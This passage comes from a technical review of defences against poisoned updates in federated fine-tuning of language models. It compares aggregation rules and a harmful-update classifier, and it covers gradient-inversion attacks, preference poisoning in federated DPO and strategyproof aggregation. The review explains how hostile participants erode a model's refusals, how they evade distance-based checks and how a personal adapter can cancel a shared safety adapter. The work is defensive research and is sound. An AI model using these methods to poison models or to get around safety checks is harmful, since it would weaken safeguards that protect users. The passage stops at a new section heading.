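With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, Krum scored highest, but it recovered only about 2 of the 40 points lost to the attack. Across the whole table, the six rules beat FedAvg in 13 cases and did worse in 11.

The abstract gives the benefit of existing defences as "at most 4%" in absolute terms, but some results exceed that. Krum gained 5.4 points with LMSYS-Chat and MaliciousGen, and DnC gained 5.8 in a run with 100 participants. With WildChat and MaliciousGen, DnC raised the string-matching score from 30.58 to 45.58 per cent but the MD-Judge score by only 3.3 points. The model apparently used more stock refusal phrases without becoming much safer.

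Many of the differences from FedAvg may be noise. When Ye and colleagues ran every rule on WildChat without an attack, the MD-Judge scores ranged from 40.00 to 46.15, differing from the FedAvg score by up to 3.3 points. Only two of the 24 results under attack improved on FedAvg by more than that. The rules still failed to restore safety, since none came within 29 points of the score without an attack.

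These results come from Llama2-7B, and the rules did better on a newer model. When Tao and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, DnC raised the MD-Judge score from 44.23 to 67.12, recovering 44 per cent of the drop the attackers caused. With MaliciousGen, FLAME, a defence against hidden triggers, raised the score from 31.35 to 69.23. FoolsGold was erratic, raising the score by 17 points against BeaverTails but lowering it by 7.5 against MaliciousGen. On Llama3.1-8B, no existing rule raised the score by more than 6 points in any of the four data combinations, so a coordinator cannot assume that a rule that works on one model will work on another.

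### Why the rules miss the attackers

Ye and colleagues attribute the failures to an overlap in what honest and hostile participants teach the model. Honest participants train it on ordinary conversations to answer requests directly and in detail, and hostile participants train it to answer harmful requests the same way. Both push the model away from refusing, so their updates may point in similar directions.

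In one experiment, researchers gave each of five datasets to two participants, for a total of six honest participants and four hostile ones. After 100 rounds, the similarities between updates showed no separate groups. The aggregation rule Krum gave two honest participants a weight of zero, and none of the four rules the researchers examined identified all the attackers.

Drawing few participants per round makes the problem worse. If three of ten participants are attackers and three are drawn at random each round, attackers form the majority in 22 of the 120 possible draws, or about 18 per cent of rounds. In such a round, the median for a parameter is an attacker's value unless the single honest value lies between the two hostile ones. The trimmed mean does not help, because with three values, trimming one from each end leaves the median and trimming none leaves the ordinary mean.

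Drawing more participants per round reduces this risk. With five, attackers have a majority in 21 of 252 possible draws, or 8 per cent, and with seven they never do. However, larger draws require more training and communication in every round.

Even an honest majority can outvote the participants that matter most for safety. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose again that a single number measured the tendency to refuse harmful requests, and that all ten participants take part:

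- Two hold safety data, and each sends +1.
- Five hold ordinary chats, and each sends −0.3.
- Three are attackers, and each sends −0.6.

The mean is

$$\frac{2\times 1-5\times 0.3-3\times 0.6}{10}=-0.13$$

and the median is −0.3. A trimmed mean that drops three values at each end also gives −0.3, and Krum with $f=3$ selects one of the −0.3 updates. All three robust rules weaken refusals more than plain averaging does, because they discard the few participants that hold safety data.

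They would do so even without the attackers, because the median of the seven honest values is still −0.3, although their mean is about +0.07. A robust rule could therefore damage an entirely honest federation if only a few members supply the refusals.

Real updates have millions of parameters, and the experiments have not shown this effect in an honest federation. In the WildChat run without an attack, the median scored 44.23, slightly above FedAvg's 43.27. All participants in that run held conversations from the same collection, so refusals were probably spread among them. The illustration applies to a federation where one or two specialist members hold most of the safety data.

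### A classifier for updates

Instead of looking for outliers, Tao and colleagues taught a classifier what harmful training looks like. Their defence, Safe-FedLLM, relies on a small program that reads changes in LoRA adapters and estimates how likely it is that harmful data caused them. The classifier works as follows:

1. Before the federation starts, the coordinator simulates local training on ordinary and harmful data and labels the resulting adapter changes.
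2. For each local step $t$, it takes the change in the adapter's $B$ matrices in the model's first layer, $B_t-B_0$, and joins these numbers into one vector.
3. It scales the vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts. The result is $\tilde{x}$.
4. It fits a logistic regression, $s=\sigma(a^{\top}\tilde{x}+c)$, in which $s$ is the estimated probability of harmful training and $a$ and $c$ are learned from the labelled examples.

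The classifier then stays fixed while the federation trains. Tao and colleagues use three methods to calculate each participant's security factor $w_k$, a number between 0 and 1, from the classifier's probabilities.

**Step-Level** examines the adapter after every local step and flags the step if $s$ is at least 0.8. A participant's security factor is the share of its steps that are unflagged, with older rounds counting for less. If 2 of a participant's 10 steps are flagged in its first round, its factor is about 0.8.

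**Client-Level** examines only the final update in each round, converts $s$ into a factor, and averages each participant's factors over the rounds they took part in. The conversion is mild, so an update with $s=1$ still gets a factor of about 0.13.

**Shadow-Level** has each participant train a second adapter that never enters the merge. If the classifier flags a share $\rho$ of its steps, the factor is $(1-\rho)^7$. One flagged step in ten reduces the factor to 0.48, and three in ten reduce it to 0.08.

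The coordinator then merges the updates $\Delta_k$ by a modified form of FedAvg:

$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^t+\sum_{k\in S^t}\frac{n_k w_k}{\sum_{i\in S^t}n_i w_i}\,\Delta_k$$

Suppose three participants hold 500 examples each, and their factors are 1, 1 and 0.08. The third participant gets about 4 per cent of the weight instead of 33 per cent. But if all three had a factor of 0.08, each would still get 33 per cent, because the weights must add up to one. The coordinator therefore skips the round and keeps the old model when the average factor is below 0.2.

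### How well the classifier works

The table shows MD-Judge scores, as percentages, for runs whose honest data came from LMSYS-Chat. Three of the ten participants were hostile in every row except the first.

| Method | Llama3.1-8B, BeaverTails | Llama3.1-8B, MaliciousGen | Qwen2.5-7B, BeaverTails | Qwen2.5-7B, MaliciousGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 75.77 | 75.77 | 96.15 | 96.73 |
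| FedAvg | 14.81 | 12.31 | 44.23 | 31.35 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.58 | 15.38 | 59.04 | 60.58 |
| DnC | 16.92 | 14.81 | 67.12 | 63.27 |
| Step-Level | 76.35 | 74.42 | 58.46 | 92.12 |
| Client-Level | 65.96 | 78.08 | 56.73 | 73.27 |
| Shadow-Level | 77.12 | 79.04 | 96.92 | 96.35 |

Shadow-Level restored the score to within a point of its no-attack level, or above it, in all four columns. On Llama3.1-8B with BeaverTails, it scored 77.12, compared with 20.58 for Multi-Krum. Helpfulness was 3.20, almost the same as with FedAvg under attack. Step-Level and Client-Level were less consistent, and on Qwen2.5-7B with BeaverTails both scored lower than DnC, which needs no labelled examples.

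Detection rates are also high on Llama3.1-8B, where Shadow-Level caught at least 99.35 per cent of malicious samples and wrongly flagged at most 0.57 per cent of honest ones across all shares of attackers and combinations of datasets. With LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails and three attackers, Client-Level caught every malicious sample but wrongly flagged 7.5 per cent of the honest ones.

Almost perfect detection did not always restore the model's safety. When half the participants were hostile and the honest data came from WildChat, Shadow-Level made almost no errors, but the MD-Judge scores were 41.54 against BeaverTails and 36.73 against MaliciousGen, compared with about 53 without attackers. Excluding the attackers stops their influence but does not supply the refusals that five more honest participants would have contributed.

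Training took 2 hours and 40 minutes with any of the three variants, 5 minutes longer than with FedAvg. Tao and colleagues assume that participants using Shadow-Level train both adapters in parallel, which they report doubles the memory needed, from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes. Many owners of a single graphics card would not have that much available.

### Indistinguishable or separable?

Ye and colleagues describe honest and hostile updates as indistinguishable, while Tao and colleagues call them separable. Both can be right, because two groups of updates can differ clearly in one direction and still look alike when compared by overall distance.

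Suppose an update has 1,000 parameters, each with independent noise of variance 1, and harmful training shifts just one of them by 5. The average squared distance between two honest updates is 2,000, and between an honest and a hostile one it is 2,025. A rule based on distance could hardly detect this 1.25 per cent difference. But a classifier that uses only the shifted parameter, with a threshold halfway between the groups, would misclassify only about 0.6 per cent of updates.

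A classifier needs labelled examples to find that parameter, and Tao and colleagues had them. They trained their classifier on other records from the same four datasets that the honest and hostile participants used, and removed overlapping records so that it could not simply recognise examples it had seen. Their plots of separate groups also depend on labels, because they used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups.

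The results therefore show that the classifier can recognise new records from sources it was trained on, but not whether it detects harmful training in general or only features specific to BeaverTails and MaliciousGen, such as topic or writing style. None of the experiments, including those in the appendix, tests the classifier on an attack dataset absent from its training, or against an attacker that adapts to the defence. Each hostile participant also held only harmful data. A careless participant with 25 harmful examples among 500 would probably produce an update with much weaker signs of harmful training.

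A more informative test would train the classifier with BeaverTails and then run the attack with MaliciousGen. It should also include honest participants with unusual data, such as content moderators whose records pair harmful requests with refusals. If the classifier flagged these participants, the federation would lose safety data it needs.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge three further limits:

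- Participants must start their adapters from the same random numbers that the coordinator used to train the classifier, which may be hard to ensure in practice.
- A classifier trained for one model may work poorly on another, so a new base model may need a new classifier.
- The updates change as the shared model learns, which makes the classifier less precise in later rounds.

Because of this drift, Step-Level and Client-Level stop updating the security factors after round 20 of 100. They keep applying the old factors to whatever a participant sends, so they would not respond if the participant's data changed later.

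Shadow-Level avoids the drift by using a separate adapter, but this creates a trust problem that Tao and colleagues do not discuss. The participant maintains the second adapter on its own machine, and the coordinator must take the participant's word that it trained both adapters on the same data. The most accurate variant therefore depends on the participant's cooperation, as a local filter does. Client-Level is more reliable in this respect because it examines the update that the coordinator merges.

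Some methods examine the direction of updates without using labelled examples. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, Xu, Zhang and Hu argue that measuring the size of updates fails to reveal hidden triggers, because attackers who preserve a model's ordinary performance send updates of ordinary size. Their method, AlignIns, first measures the angle between each update and the current shared model, then calculates the fraction of the update's largest entries that have the same sign as the majority of participants' updates.

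AlignIns removes any update that is too far from the median on either measure and limits the length of the rest. Unlike Safe-FedLLM, it needs no prior examples of an attack. But it treats unusual updates as suspicious, so it could remove the updates from the two participants with safety data in the illustration above.

### Testing the returned models

A coordinator can also judge an update by its effect. The coordinator adds the update to the shared model, tests the result on harmful requests and ordinary tasks, and compares the scores with those of the shared model before the round. This method needs no assumption about how updates are distributed, and it measures the behaviour the coordinator cares about.

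The comparison with the previous model matters because honest training can also produce an unsafe model, as it did in the WildChat run without attackers. A fixed threshold, such as 80 per cent safe answers, could have excluded every participant in that run.

Small changes are hard to detect in one round. With 500 harmful requests and a safety rate near 50 per cent, the standard error of a score is about 2.2 percentage points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 3.2 points, so a drop of less than 6 points could easily be due to chance. Ten local steps may change the safety score by less than that. The coordinator can add up the evidence over several rounds, but by then it has already merged some of the updates.

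Testing also takes a lot of computation. If three participants each return a model in every one of 100 rounds, sending 500 requests to each of the 300 models produces 150,000 answers to score. The coordinator could test a random sample of models, or only those that another method has flagged.

*Ghost in the Cloud*, an ICLR 2026 paper, found that a single hostile participant could pass checks for both task performance and harmful outputs. Passing these checks is therefore weak evidence of honesty, though failing them is a good reason to investigate. A coordinator could still use them to find careless participants, which do not try to hide anything.

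### Inspection and secure aggregation

Every method so far needs access to individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. In a common version, participants add random numbers to their updates, chosen so that the random numbers cancel in the total. Suppose three participants want to send +1, −0.3 and −0.6. They add 52, −20 and −32, so the coordinator receives 53, −20.3 and −32.6. The sum is 0.1, as it would be without the random numbers, but the separate values reveal nothing useful.

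Secure aggregation shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates. That is enough for FedAvg, but the coordinator can no longer calculate a median, compare updates, run a classifier on them or test the returned models individually. Fung and colleagues state that FoolsGold assumes participants do not use secure aggregation.

Participants have good reason to want their individual updates hidden from the coordinator, because the updates can reveal private text. An attacker who sees an update can search for text that would have produced the same update. According to *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026), recent methods can recover the original text almost perfectly. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) argues that researchers had underestimated the danger in practical training. A coordinator that collects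 individual updates to keep the model safe can therefore put participants' privacy at risk.

But hiding individual updates does not fully protect privacy. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) recovered private text from the merged update alone. The attacker is an ordinary participant that follows the protocol. It can calculate the merged update from the models it receives before and after a round, so secure aggregation would not stop it.

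With this method, the attacker recovers a few sentences, subtracts their effect from the merged update and then searches for more. It recovered up to 80.2 per cent of the other participants' sentences exactly. In one test with the 160-million-parameter model Pythia-160M, four participants contributed 128 short sentences from film reviews, and the attacker recovered 100 of them. The first pass found 51, and repeated subtraction revealed the other 49.

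Recovery fell as the merged update covered more text, to between 41 and 43 per cent with 512 sentences. The method was less precise on longer texts. With e-mails of up to 96 tokens, a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong, although the abstract claims 100 per cent precision, meaning that every recovered sentence was genuine.

Shrikanth and colleagues also tested defences. Limiting the size of the gradients had no effect on recovery, but every level of random noise they tried reduced exact recovery to zero. Noise could also make harmful updates harder to recognise, but Tao and colleagues did not test this.

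The attack applies to full fine-tuning, in which participants update all of the model's parameters, and it works best on one family of model designs. A federation that exchanges only LoRA adapters gives the attacker less information, because the attack relies on changes in parts of the model that LoRA normally leaves frozen. However, other researchers have reconstructed text from individual adapter updates, so exchanging only adapters is not safe either.

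Cryptography allows a limited check on hidden updates, in which a participant proves that the length of its update is within an agreed limit. If ten participants have equal weight and the limit is 1, each can move the merged model by at most 0.1 per round. The limit rules out the extreme updates that, in the proof by Blanchard and colleagues, let one participant determine the whole result.

Limiting the size of updates does little against participants that train normally on harmful data, since their updates may be no larger than anyone else's. Safe-FedLLM discards an update's size before classifying it and relies entirely on its direction, which a proof of size does not cover.

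The coordinator could instead run its inspection in protected hardware. Participants would encrypt their updates so that only an attested program could read them, and the program would inspect each one and release only the merged model. The coordinator could then use a median, Krum or a classifier without seeing any individual update. Participants would have to trust the hardware, and they would still need protection against attacks on the merged update.

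## Telling a false preference from an honest disagreement

Even if a coordinator can inspect every update and participants can prove which program they ran on which data, neither check helps much when a participant prefers different answers. A clinic in a remote area might label direct advice about drug doses as better than a referral because its patients have no doctor nearby. An attacker might submit the same labels to make the model less cautious. The coordinator's options depend partly on how the federation uses such labels to train a model.

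### How a federation learns preferences

The most direct method is federated DPO, in which participants train with the DPO loss and the coordinator merges their updates by FedAvg. Jiang and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathcal{L}^{i}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta;\pi_{\text{ref}}) $$

where $\mathcal{L}^{i}_{\text{DPO}}$ is the loss on participant $i$'s pairs and $w_i$ is its share of all the pairs. If two participants rank the same two answers in opposite orders, their updates pull the model in opposite directions.

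Other designs first learn a separate model of what participants prefer and then use it to train the language model. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained a small predictor with FedAvg. The predictor takes some of a group's answers to Pew Research Center opinion surveys and predicts the rest. On groups not used in training, its alignment score was about 4 per cent higher than a centrally trained predictor's, and fairness between groups was nearly the same. Srewa and colleagues also report 46 per cent faster convergence, after 634 federated rounds instead of 1,180 central passes. But each group made six local passes per round, or about 3,800 in total, so the gain is in rounds, not computation.

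A federation can also leave the reward with the participants. In the method that Fan, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *FedRLHF*, propose, participant $k$ trains its own copy of the model on

$$R_k=R_k^0+\lambda H_k$$

where $R_k^0$ is the reward from the task, $H_k$ is local human feedback and $\lambda$ sets how much the feedback counts. The coordinator averages only the model updates. With ten users of a film-rating service, accuracy at predicting high ratings rose from 62.86 to 77.71 per cent over five rounds. The benefit was uneven, since the correlation between predicted and actual preferences ranged from 0.06 for one user to 0.61 for another. In a test with GPT-2 and five participants, the average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68, but Fan and colleagues ran it with only one random seed. Software simulated the human feedback in both tests.

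In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) have participants train a selector, a model that picks the better of two answers. The coordinator then uses the selector to label answers from its own language model, and trains that model on the labels with DPO. A variant called FedBiscuit trains three or five selectors, each with a group of participants who have similar preferences, and labels the answers by the selectors' majority vote.

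The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's summaries to human ones. The preference data came from 53 raters, and the selectors started from Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google.

| Method | Gemma-2B, win rate (%) | Llama-2-7B, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 67.27 | 76.79 |
| Federated DPO | 49.03 | 77.02 |
| One selector | 77.34 | 86.22 |
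| Three selectors | 83.81 | 91.32 |
| Five selectors | 83.12 | 89.93 |

Federated DPO made Gemma-2B worse and left Llama-2-7B almost unchanged. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO works best on answers resembling the model's own, but the raters had compared summaries from other sources. Using several selectors helped here, but a single selector did better when the selectors were built on two other models. The raters had met regularly to agree on standards, so the groups had little disagreement to capture.

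None of the main experiments with these three systems includes a hostile participant. FedBiscuit's vote might block three like-minded attackers out of ten, because they could end up sharing one selector and lose every vote by two to one, but it would block three sincere dissenters in the same way. Participants also report how well each selector fits their own data, so an attacker could lie to get into another group.

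### Does the reference model drift?

Jiang and colleagues describe a problem specific to federated DPO, which they call reference drift. Participants that use different reference models in the DPO loss are in effect optimising different rewards. For participants $i$ and $j$, the difference in reward is

$$\Delta r_{ij}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi^{i}_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi^{j}_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{j}_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{i}_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

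The model in training cancels out, leaving only the two references. If everyone keeps the same frozen reference, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and there is no drift. A second measure in the paper, of how far a participant's reference has moved from the original, is also zero when the reference is frozen.

A coordinator can therefore prevent drift among honest participants by sending them all the same reference once. With LoRA this takes no extra memory if training starts from the plain base model, because the base model with the adapter switched off is the reference.

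Jiang and colleagues illustrate drift with two participants that have opposite preferences about one pair of answers and references that lean in opposite directions. Their updates cancel, and the shared model stops improving. This would also happen with equal references, contrary to the paper's claim. At the start of training, the model equals the shared reference, so the two participants' gradients have the same size and opposite signs, and their average is zero. The updates cancel because the participants disagree, and no choice of reference removes that disagreement.

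In a small experiment with a 16-million-parameter model and 120 preference pairs, training on pooled data lowered the loss to about 0.42. Federated DPO without synchronised references stayed at 0.68 to 0.70, close to the 0.693 of a model that has learned nothing. Replacing every participant's reference with the current shared model every four rounds lowered the loss to about 0.62. The best distributed run, in which participants exchanged models with their neighbours and never changed their references, reached 0.55.

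Jiang and colleagues present the run with frozen references as an example of drift. But if all five participants started from the same model, their references were identical throughout and could not have drifted. In that case, the result favours freezing the reference over updating it. The comparison is rough either way, because every reset would have returned the loss to 0.693 if they measured it against the current reference.

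### The same messages from two different worlds

Disagreement itself is harder to deal with. Suppose ten participants compare a cautious answer A with a more permissive answer B.

1. In one world, seven participants prefer A, and three sincerely prefer B.
2. In another world, the same seven prefer A, and the other three are attackers who send exactly the pairs that sincere supporters of B would have sent.
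3. The coordinator receives the same messages in both worlds, so any rule based on those messages alone produces the same merged model. A rule that involves chance produces each possible model with the same probability.
4. The coordinator wants to count the three in the first world and ignore them in the second. No such rule can do both.

The formula that reward models and DPO use to turn scores into preferences, known as the Bradley–Terry model, makes it possible to calculate what is at stake. If the margin $m$ is the difference between the scores of A and B, the probability of preferring A is $\sigma(m)$. If each of ten participants prefers A in 90 per cent of comparisons, the margin is

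$$m=\log\frac{0.9}{0.1}\approx 2.20$$

Now suppose that three of them reverse their labels, so that each prefers B 90 per cent of the time. If all ten contribute equally many comparisons, the pooled share for A and the new margin are

$$0.7\times 0.9+0.3\times 0.1=0.66,\qquad m=\log\frac{0.66}{0.34}\approx 0.66$$

Three participants out of ten have removed 70 per cent of the margin. One would have reduced it to 1.52 and two to 1.05, while five would have reduced it to zero. Other ways of combining the same labels give different results:

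| Rule | Margin for A | Implied preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the labels | 0.66 | 66% |
| Average the ten margins | 0.88 | 71% |
| Take the median margin | 2.20 | 90% |

The median completely removes the three participants' influence, which makes it the best of these rules if they are attackers but means ignoring nearly a third of the federation if they are sincere. Any choice of robust aggregation rule therefore risks either letting attackers influence the result or ignoring sincere participants.

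The majority's answer still ranks higher under all three rules, but that may not be enough to make the trained model refuse. The ideal DPO solution multiplies the reference model's odds between the two answers by $e^{m/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor is about 3.5 billion without the reversed labels and about 760 with them. A reference model can easily give a short compliant answer more than 760 times the probability of a long refusal, in which case the trained model would still favour compliance.

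An attacker can also target topics that few others cover. If only two honest participants have comparisons on a topic and three attackers add their own, the pooled share for A is 42 per cent and the margin is −0.32. The attackers are then the majority on this topic, although they make up less than a third of the federation.

The argument applies only where an attacker copies what a sincere participant could plausibly send. A coordinator can reasonably exclude a participant that holds only unaligned data, like the attackers in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, whatever its motives. Collecting more rounds of data helps if the attackers make mistakes or change their behaviour, but not if they keep up the imitation.

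Jiang and colleagues accept that no existing method solves this problem. As a research direction, they propose assuming that honest participants' preferences lie within a certain distance of a common starting point, and treating anyone further away as hostile. This would give the coordinator a clear rule, but it defines honesty by distance, so the coordinator would treat a sincere community outside the limit as hostile and accept an attacker inside it.

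### What can break the tie

The coordinator needs some information or commitment besides the messages. Each source of it has a cost, and honest minorities often pay it.

Verified identity can show that three participants are separate organisations rather than one with three accounts. It also gives participants something to lose if an audit exposes them. But a verified hospital can still lie about its preferences. Requiring credentials favours established institutions over informal groups, and people whose views put them at risk may not want to join under their own names.

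Jiang and colleagues suggest appointing a few trusted participants as anchors. The coordinator would then discard any update whose direction differs too much from theirs. This stops an attacker that pushes the whole model away from safe behaviour. The filter cannot separate an attacker from a sincere dissenter who disagrees with the anchors on the same topic, since either both pass or both fail. The anchors' views become the standard, so a minority with no anchor of its own can influence the model only if the filter's threshold is loose enough.

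A federation can also fix some preferences in advance and exclude them from the vote. Suppose all participants agree before training that the model must refuse to help anyone build a chemical weapon. The coordinator can then reject preference pairs that favour such help without determining whether the sender is sincere, because it would reject them either way. Jiang and colleagues propose a related check that compares participants' preferences on selected prompts with behaviour already known to be safe.

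Fixed rules are the best way to protect the most important limits, but they give whoever writes them power over everyone else. A ban on weapon instructions will probably have wide support, but one on "dangerous medical advice" could cover the advice the remote clinic joined for. The list of rules should therefore be short and specific, and participants should see it before they contribute data.

For the remaining questions, the coordinator can look for outside evidence. An auditor could visit the clinic and confirm that its patients have no doctor nearby. A survey could show whether the population that a participant claims to represent holds the view it reports. Medical guidelines could show that one of the answers is wrong. Such evidence lets the coordinator examine the reason for a disagreement, which none of the statistical rules can do, but gathering it takes time and money. This approach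 also tends to place the burden of proof on the participant with the unusual view, and existing surveys and guidelines often have the least information about small or neglected groups.

A coordinator that has none of these can still estimate which mistake would be worse. Ignoring a sincere minority probably does more harm than admitting a few attackers when the question is about tone or style, but the reverse may be true when it is about overdoses.

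### Poisoned preferences in a pooled dataset

Most research on false preferences assumes that a developer holds all the data in one place. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on models with about 7 billion parameters. They found that poisoning 0.5 per cent of the preference data could be enough to plant harmful behaviour in a model trained by DPO. Attacks with a hidden trigger needed at least 4 per cent when the model was trained with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning.

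Theoretical work has since examined how many labels an attacker has to change. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, consider an attacker that can reverse existing labels but cannot add new pairs. They study log-linear models, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. In such a model, reversing a label changes the training gradient by a fixed amount, however far training has progressed. The number of reversed labels must therefore satisfy

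$$|F|\ \ge\ \frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the loss on the honest data, measured at the model the attacker wants, and $\varepsilon$ is how much error in the final gradient the attacker accepts. The more strongly the honest data pulls away from the attacker's target, the more labels the attacker has to reverse.

Yang and colleagues also tested reversed labels on comparisons taken from Reddit. With 7 of 50 labels reversed, the retrained model was 0.224 away from the honestly trained one. In their attack tests, the retrained models came within about 0.012 of the attacker's target. The researchers had built that target from a set of seven reversals, so they knew seven would be enough. The test therefore does not show that an attacker could reach any target by changing 14 per cent of the labels.

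Some of this carries over to a federation. If all participants took a single gradient step from the same model in each round, the weighted average of their updates would equal one step on the pooled data, and a reversed label would have the same effect in both settings. Participants usually take several steps, and the coordinator selects only a few participants per round, so the match is approximate.

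Yang and colleagues also let the attacker choose labels from the whole dataset, whereas a federated participant controls only its own records and does not see the others. The participant can, however, add new pairs or manipulate its update directly. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested an attack on 0.5 per cent of the data. In a federation of ten participants with 500 pairs each, that is 25 pairs, or a twentieth of what one participant holds, so a single hostile participant has more than enough pairs for an attack of that size.

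Averaging may still weaken such an attack. It seems to have done so in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues when only one participant in ten held poisoned data. But those experiments did not involve preferences, and nobody seems to have repeated the 0.5 per cent attack on federated DPO.

The theory also offers a possible defence. Yang and colleagues give conditions under which no attack that reverses a given number of labels can succeed. A central developer can check these conditions for a particular target, at least for simple models. The check requires the features of every comparison in the dataset, which the coordinator of a federation does not have.

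### Honest participants with a reason to exaggerate

A participant need not be hostile to send false preferences. Suppose five hospitals choose how cautious a model should be about drug doses, on a scale where higher numbers mean more caution. They want 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8. If the coordinator uses the average, the result is 5.6. The hospital that wants 8 can get exactly that by reporting 20, because

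$$\frac{4+5+5+6+20}{5}=8$$

Limiting reports to 10 would reduce the effect of exaggerating, giving an average of 6. The median would be 5 whether the hospital reported 8, 10 or 20, so it would gain nothing by exaggerating.

A participant can exaggerate in preference data by reporting more certainty than it has. A participant that prefers A 70 per cent of the time has a margin of 0.85. If it reports A 99 per cent of the time, its margin rises to 4.60. In a federation of ten that averages margins, this raises the average by 0.37. If the coordinator pools the labels instead, the share for A rises by only 2.9 percentage points. Pooling is therefore less sensitive to exaggeration, but it doesn't limit the influence of participants that submit more pairs.

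Some fairness measures make exaggeration more rewarding. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* describes a method in which groups score the model's answers and the coordinator gives more influence to groups that have been less satisfied so far. A group $g$ with a past score of $h_g$ gets the weight

$$\alpha_g=\frac{\exp\big((1-h_g)/0.1\big)}{\sum_{g'}\exp\big((1-h_{g'})/0.1\big)}$$

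When the groups' scores differ enough, the coordinator gives more weight to groups with lower scores. If four groups report a score of 0.9 and a fifth reports 0.2, the fifth gets 99.6 per cent of the weight. A group that the model serves badly deserves this extra weight. But the groups calculate their own scores, so a satisfied group can gain influence by giving every answer low marks, with slightly higher ones for the answers it prefers. A cap on any group's weight would limit this, though it would also limit the help for a group that is badly served.

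Economists call a decision rule strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences lack this property. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad by overstating its preference about a feature nobody cares about. This distorts the trade-offs on everything else.

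Making a method strategyproof can greatly reduce how well it serves its raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable average benefit to the raters, however much data it has. The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can serve the group badly.

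This is a worst case, and further assumptions soften it. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating a reward for each rater, taking the median for each feature and then choosing cautiously within the remaining uncertainty. They assume that a model can combine the features freely, so that it could, for example, become more cautious without becoming less detailed. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the method then falls short of the best result by at most

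$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+\kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater, and $\kappa^{*}$ measures how poorly those comparisons cover the behaviour of the best model. A rater's possible gain from lying also shrinks as $n$ grows.

The term $\sqrt{d/k}$ is small only when there are many more raters ($k$) than features ($d$). The other term grows with the number of raters, so if $k$ doubles, each rater must provide four times as many comparisons to keep that term constant. A federation of thousands of phones might have enough raters but too few comparisons from each, while ten hospitals would have too few raters. The guarantee is therefore weak in both cases, although the median may work better in practice.

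Strategyproof rules remove a self-interested participant's incentive to lie, but they aren't designed to stop attacks. A participant that wants a harmful model can say so truthfully, and the rule then counts its preference like any other.

### Separate adapters

Some researchers would avoid the forced compromise. Jiang and colleagues point to personal adapters, mixtures of models and models that users can steer in response to the objection that conflicting preferences cannot be merged. Everyone could share a base model, while each participant or group would train a small adapter. The seven supporters of A and the three supporters of B would then each get the behavior they prefer.

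Separate adapters work well where a preference affects only the people who hold it. If the three participants want shorter answers or a different tone, nobody else has a reason to object. Separate adapters also limit the damage a false preference can do to others, because an attacker would mostly distort its own adapter. Participants gain little by exaggerating their preferences, because they no longer have to outvote anyone.

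However, separate adapters give up part of what participants gain by training together. A clinic with 500 preference pairs would have to train its adapter mostly on those pairs. Grouping similar participants, as FedBiscuit does, would give each adapter more data, but somebody would still have to settle disagreements within each group and over any part of the model that everyone shares.

Separate adapters also do not help when the harm falls on outsiders. If B contains instructions for a weapon, a personal adapter gives the three participants what a common rule should deny them, whether or not they are sincere. Jiang and colleagues list how to enforce common safety limits across personal adapters as an open question.

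One technical option is to train a shared safety adapter and add each participant's personal adapter to it:

$$W=W_0+B_{\text{safe}}A_{\text{safe}}+B_kA_k$$

This does not protect against the participant itself. Because the adapters' corrections are added together, a personal adapter of the same rank can cancel the safety adapter exactly. Ordinary training on unaligned data could push the personal adapter toward doing so, even if the participant doesn't intend it.

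The alternatives that Jiang and colleagues mention all need someone with authority over the adapters. The coordinator could test each uploaded adapter, adjust updates that would cross a safety limit, or require every participant to train on a common set of safety data. The first two require the coordinator to see the adapters, which participants may have kept private because they reveal sensitive preferences. The common safety training works only until a participant trains again without that data.

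Control over where the model runs is therefore more important than how the federation divides it into adapters. If the coordinator hosts the model, it can check requests and answers with a filter that participants cannot alter, and it can withdraw an adapter that fails its tests. However, hosting lets the coordinator see the requests, unless the filter runs in protected hardware. If participants download the model, they enforce the limits themselves. Contracts and audits can hold a known hospital to those limits, but an anonymous participant can remove the safety adapter and keep the rest.

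## Repairing and testing the merged model before release

Filters, inspection and rules for conflicting preferences are meant to keep harmful behavior out of the model during training. A coordinator can also assume that some got in and train the merged model again before release. This repair doesn't require the participants' cooperation or their individual updates, so it works alongside secure aggregation.

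### The repair and its results

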